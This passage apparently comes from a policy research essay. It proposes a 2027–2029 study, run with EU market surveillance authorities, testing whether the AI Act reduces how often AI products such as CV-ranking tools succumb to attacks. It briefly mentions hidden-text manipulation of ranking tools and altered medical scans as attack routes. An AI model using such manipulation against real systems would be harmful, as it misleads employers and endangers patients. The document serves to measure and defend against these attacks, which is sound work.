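The public register will be the most useful source for outsiders because they can draw a random sample from it, but it will leave out many systems. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI in regulated products and older systems covered by the exemption don't have to appear at all. Providers must also register systems that fall in a listed area but that they have decided aren't high-risk, with a short explanation, so researchers can check whether that group includes weak products.

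An outsider can look up a registered system's certificate but not the applicants that a notified body refused. Both are needed to work out how well the assessors separate weak systems from robust ones. Self-assessed systems have no refusals, because the provider can keep repairing and retesting until it is willing to sign the declaration of conformity.

Incident reports will miss many successful attacks because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An attack that gets one unqualified applicant shortlisted may not count. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, since device law covers the rest. But a provider investigating a serious incident must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authorities, which should make it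 easier to trace a failure back to the assessment.

Providers must keep their documents for ten years, but the Act's list of what to keep doesn't include a working copy of the assessed version, which researchers would need to attack it again. The records also may not show how many attacks failed. The Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use it to ask providers to count the attacks they detect and block. Those counts would supply part of the total number of attempted attacks, the denominator missing from incident collections.

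Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can order a provider to fix a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. When an authority restricts a system that doesn't comply, it has to tell the Commission and other member states whether the cause was the system or a shortcoming in the standards. If the Commission published these explanations, researchers could use them to distinguish bad assessments from bad standards.

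### A study from 2027 to 2029

The proposed study has three parts. The first estimates whether the Act makes systems harder to attack, the second estimates how many of the systems declared compliant are weak, and the third tests the assessors.

A national market surveillance authority should run the study, or at least take part. Few companies will volunteer to be attacked. If they agreed as rarely as website owners agreed to Van Goethem and colleagues' tests, a sample of 160 would take about 18,000 requests. EU law allows these authorities to obtain product samples under a false identity and examine them, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. They could appoint university researchers or contractors to carry out the attacks.

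The study could proceed as follows:

1. **Spring 2027.** List the products on sale. The register will be nearly empty, so the researchers would use vendors' catalogues, public tenders and the bias audits that employers publish in New York. They would divide the products into a group that the Act will regulate and a comparison group that it won't.
2. **Before the first attack.** Publish the protocol. For each product, two testers get one day each, may use a named attack program, and finish with 100 attacked cases. A CV-ranking tool counts as weak if more than 10 of 100 unqualified applicants reach the shortlist. Other products need an equivalent rule.
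3. **Summer 2027.** Attack both groups, without telling the testers which products the Act will cover. Save the attacks and, where possible, the products.
4. **Summer 2028.** Retest a smaller sample between the two deadlines.
5. **Late 2029.** Retest everything, and attack a new random sample from the register.

One hundred cases are enough to classify most products. A product with a true attack success rate of 5% would wrongly count as weak about 1% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would go undetected about 0.6% of the time. Products close to the limit will often be misclassified, so the researchers should also publish the success rates.

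#### Choosing a comparison group

The Act's exceptions provide good comparisons. It classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud. It also classes recognising a stranger in a crowd as high-risk but exempts checking that a customer matches a passport photograph, though both use face recognition. A program that ranks suppliers' bids processes similar documents to a CV-ranking tool and may be manipulated by the same hidden text, but it isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

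Researchers can also compare systems with different deadlines. From December 2027 to August 2028, the rules will cover new stand-alone systems but not new AI in medical devices. If stand-alone systems improve more in those eight months, the Act may be the reason. But most products on sale in mid-2028 will still be older ones that are exempt, which weakens the comparison. Researchers can't simply exclude these older products, because providers partly choose which products to update.

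The table shows how much the exemption matters. It assumes that 40% of systems in both groups are weak at the start, and that this share falls to 25% among those the Act actually covers and stays at 40% for the rest. It also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a product's two results and uses the usual 80% power.

| Share of the regulated group that the Act covers at the retest | Fall in weak systems across the group | Products needed per group |
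|---|---|---|
| 30% (perhaps mid-2028) | 4.5 points | 1,800 |
| 80% (perhaps late 2029) | 12 points | 250 |
| 100% | 15 points | 160 |

A study confined to the eight months between the deadlines would therefore have to be far too large to be practical. The 2028 retest can reveal problems with the protocol and early changes, but the main result won't be available until 2029.

With 250 products per group, the first and last rounds come to 1,000 tests, or 2,000 days of work. The new sample from the register could contain 150 products, which would add 300 days. The total of 2,300 days is about ten and a half working years and would cost roughly €1.8 million at an assumed €800 a day. Software licences and the smaller 2028 round would be extra. If 45 of the 150 registered products were weak, the false-pass rate would be 30%, with a 95% range of about 23% to 38%.

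Many products will share an underlying language model. If each model is used by ten products on average, and the results of products that share a model have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of products per group rises from 250 to 475. The researchers should record which model each product uses before choosing a sample size.

#### Testing the assessors

For the third part, the researchers would build three test products, plant 32 flaws in each, and offer them to notified bodies with the full technical files. An assessor that examined all three would face 96 flaws, enough to estimate its detection rate reasonably precisely. At least one product should be a biometric system, because biometrics is the only area in which the Act requires outside assessors for stand-alone systems. The researchers would also include a version of each product without the planted flaws to check for false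 alarms.

Most stand-alone systems have no outside assessor, so the researchers should also invite providers' own compliance teams and the consultants that providers hire. Teams that accept will probably be better than average, and they will know they are being tested, so their detection rate is likely to be higher than in ordinary assessments.

#### Biases that remain

The worst problem may be the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for most products containing software and is due to apply in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first deadline. A high-risk system that falls under this law and satisfies certain of its conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Any improvement after December 2027 could come from either law. Comparing credit scoring with fraud detection removes much of this effect if the Cyber Resilience Act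 covers both. Medical devices are exempt from it, so comparing stand-alone systems with medical devices would wrongly attribute the Cyber Resilience Act's effects to the AI Act.

Providers that prepare early will already have improved by the first round, which makes the Act's effect look smaller. The effect also looks smaller if a company applies what it learned from securing its CV-ranking tool to its bid-ranking tool. Starting in spring 2027 reduces the first problem, but the design does not remove the second.

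Products that leave the market cause an error in the other direction. If the weakest fifth of CV-ranking tools disappear before 2029, the remaining tools will look better as a group even if none of them changed. Removing weak tools may be a benefit of the Act, but it doesn't make the remaining ones stronger, so the researchers should report withdrawals separately. The register will help because its entries must show whether a system has been withdrawn or recalled.

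Providers can also move out of the regulated group by declaring that their system isn't high-risk. The researchers should keep these products in their original group and attack a separate sample of products registered as not high-risk. The attackers will also have better tools in 2029, which is another source of error. The comparison group corrects for this only if the new tools work about equally well on both kinds of product.

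### What researchers can study sooner

Researchers could try the method before December 2027. Companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are a convenient sample because many announce them. A researcher could attack 80 products from certified companies and 80 similar ones from uncertified companies, which would be enough to detect a large difference in how often the attacks succeed. The study would show whether buyers are right to treat the certificate as a sign of security. A high success rate wouldn't contradict the certificate itself, which, as the Copilot case showed, doesn't cover resistance to attack.

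AI agent certificates that include attack tests, such as AIUC-1, allow a closer comparison, and the refund assistant would be a natural candidate for one. The researcher would ask each certificate holder for the test report, copy its threat model and budget, and repeat its attacks on the certified version before trying new ones. If the report includes a success rate, the researcher can use it directly as *c*. Companies that share their reports may be those with the best results, so the researcher would also report how many refuse. The scheme's operator could avoid this problem by requiring certificate holders to consent to a random retest.

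Notified bodies already examine many AI medical devices under EU device law, which includes information security requirements. These examinations are the nearest existing equivalent to the Act's outside assessments. A hospital could lend researchers an isolated copy of a program that looks for tumours in scans. They would first test it on scans altered in ways that an intruder on the hospital's network could manage, then check whether the manufacturer's file covered such an intruder. Using old scans with the names removed would avoid putting patients at risk. If the researchers finished before August 2028, they would also have a baseline for the Act's second deadline.
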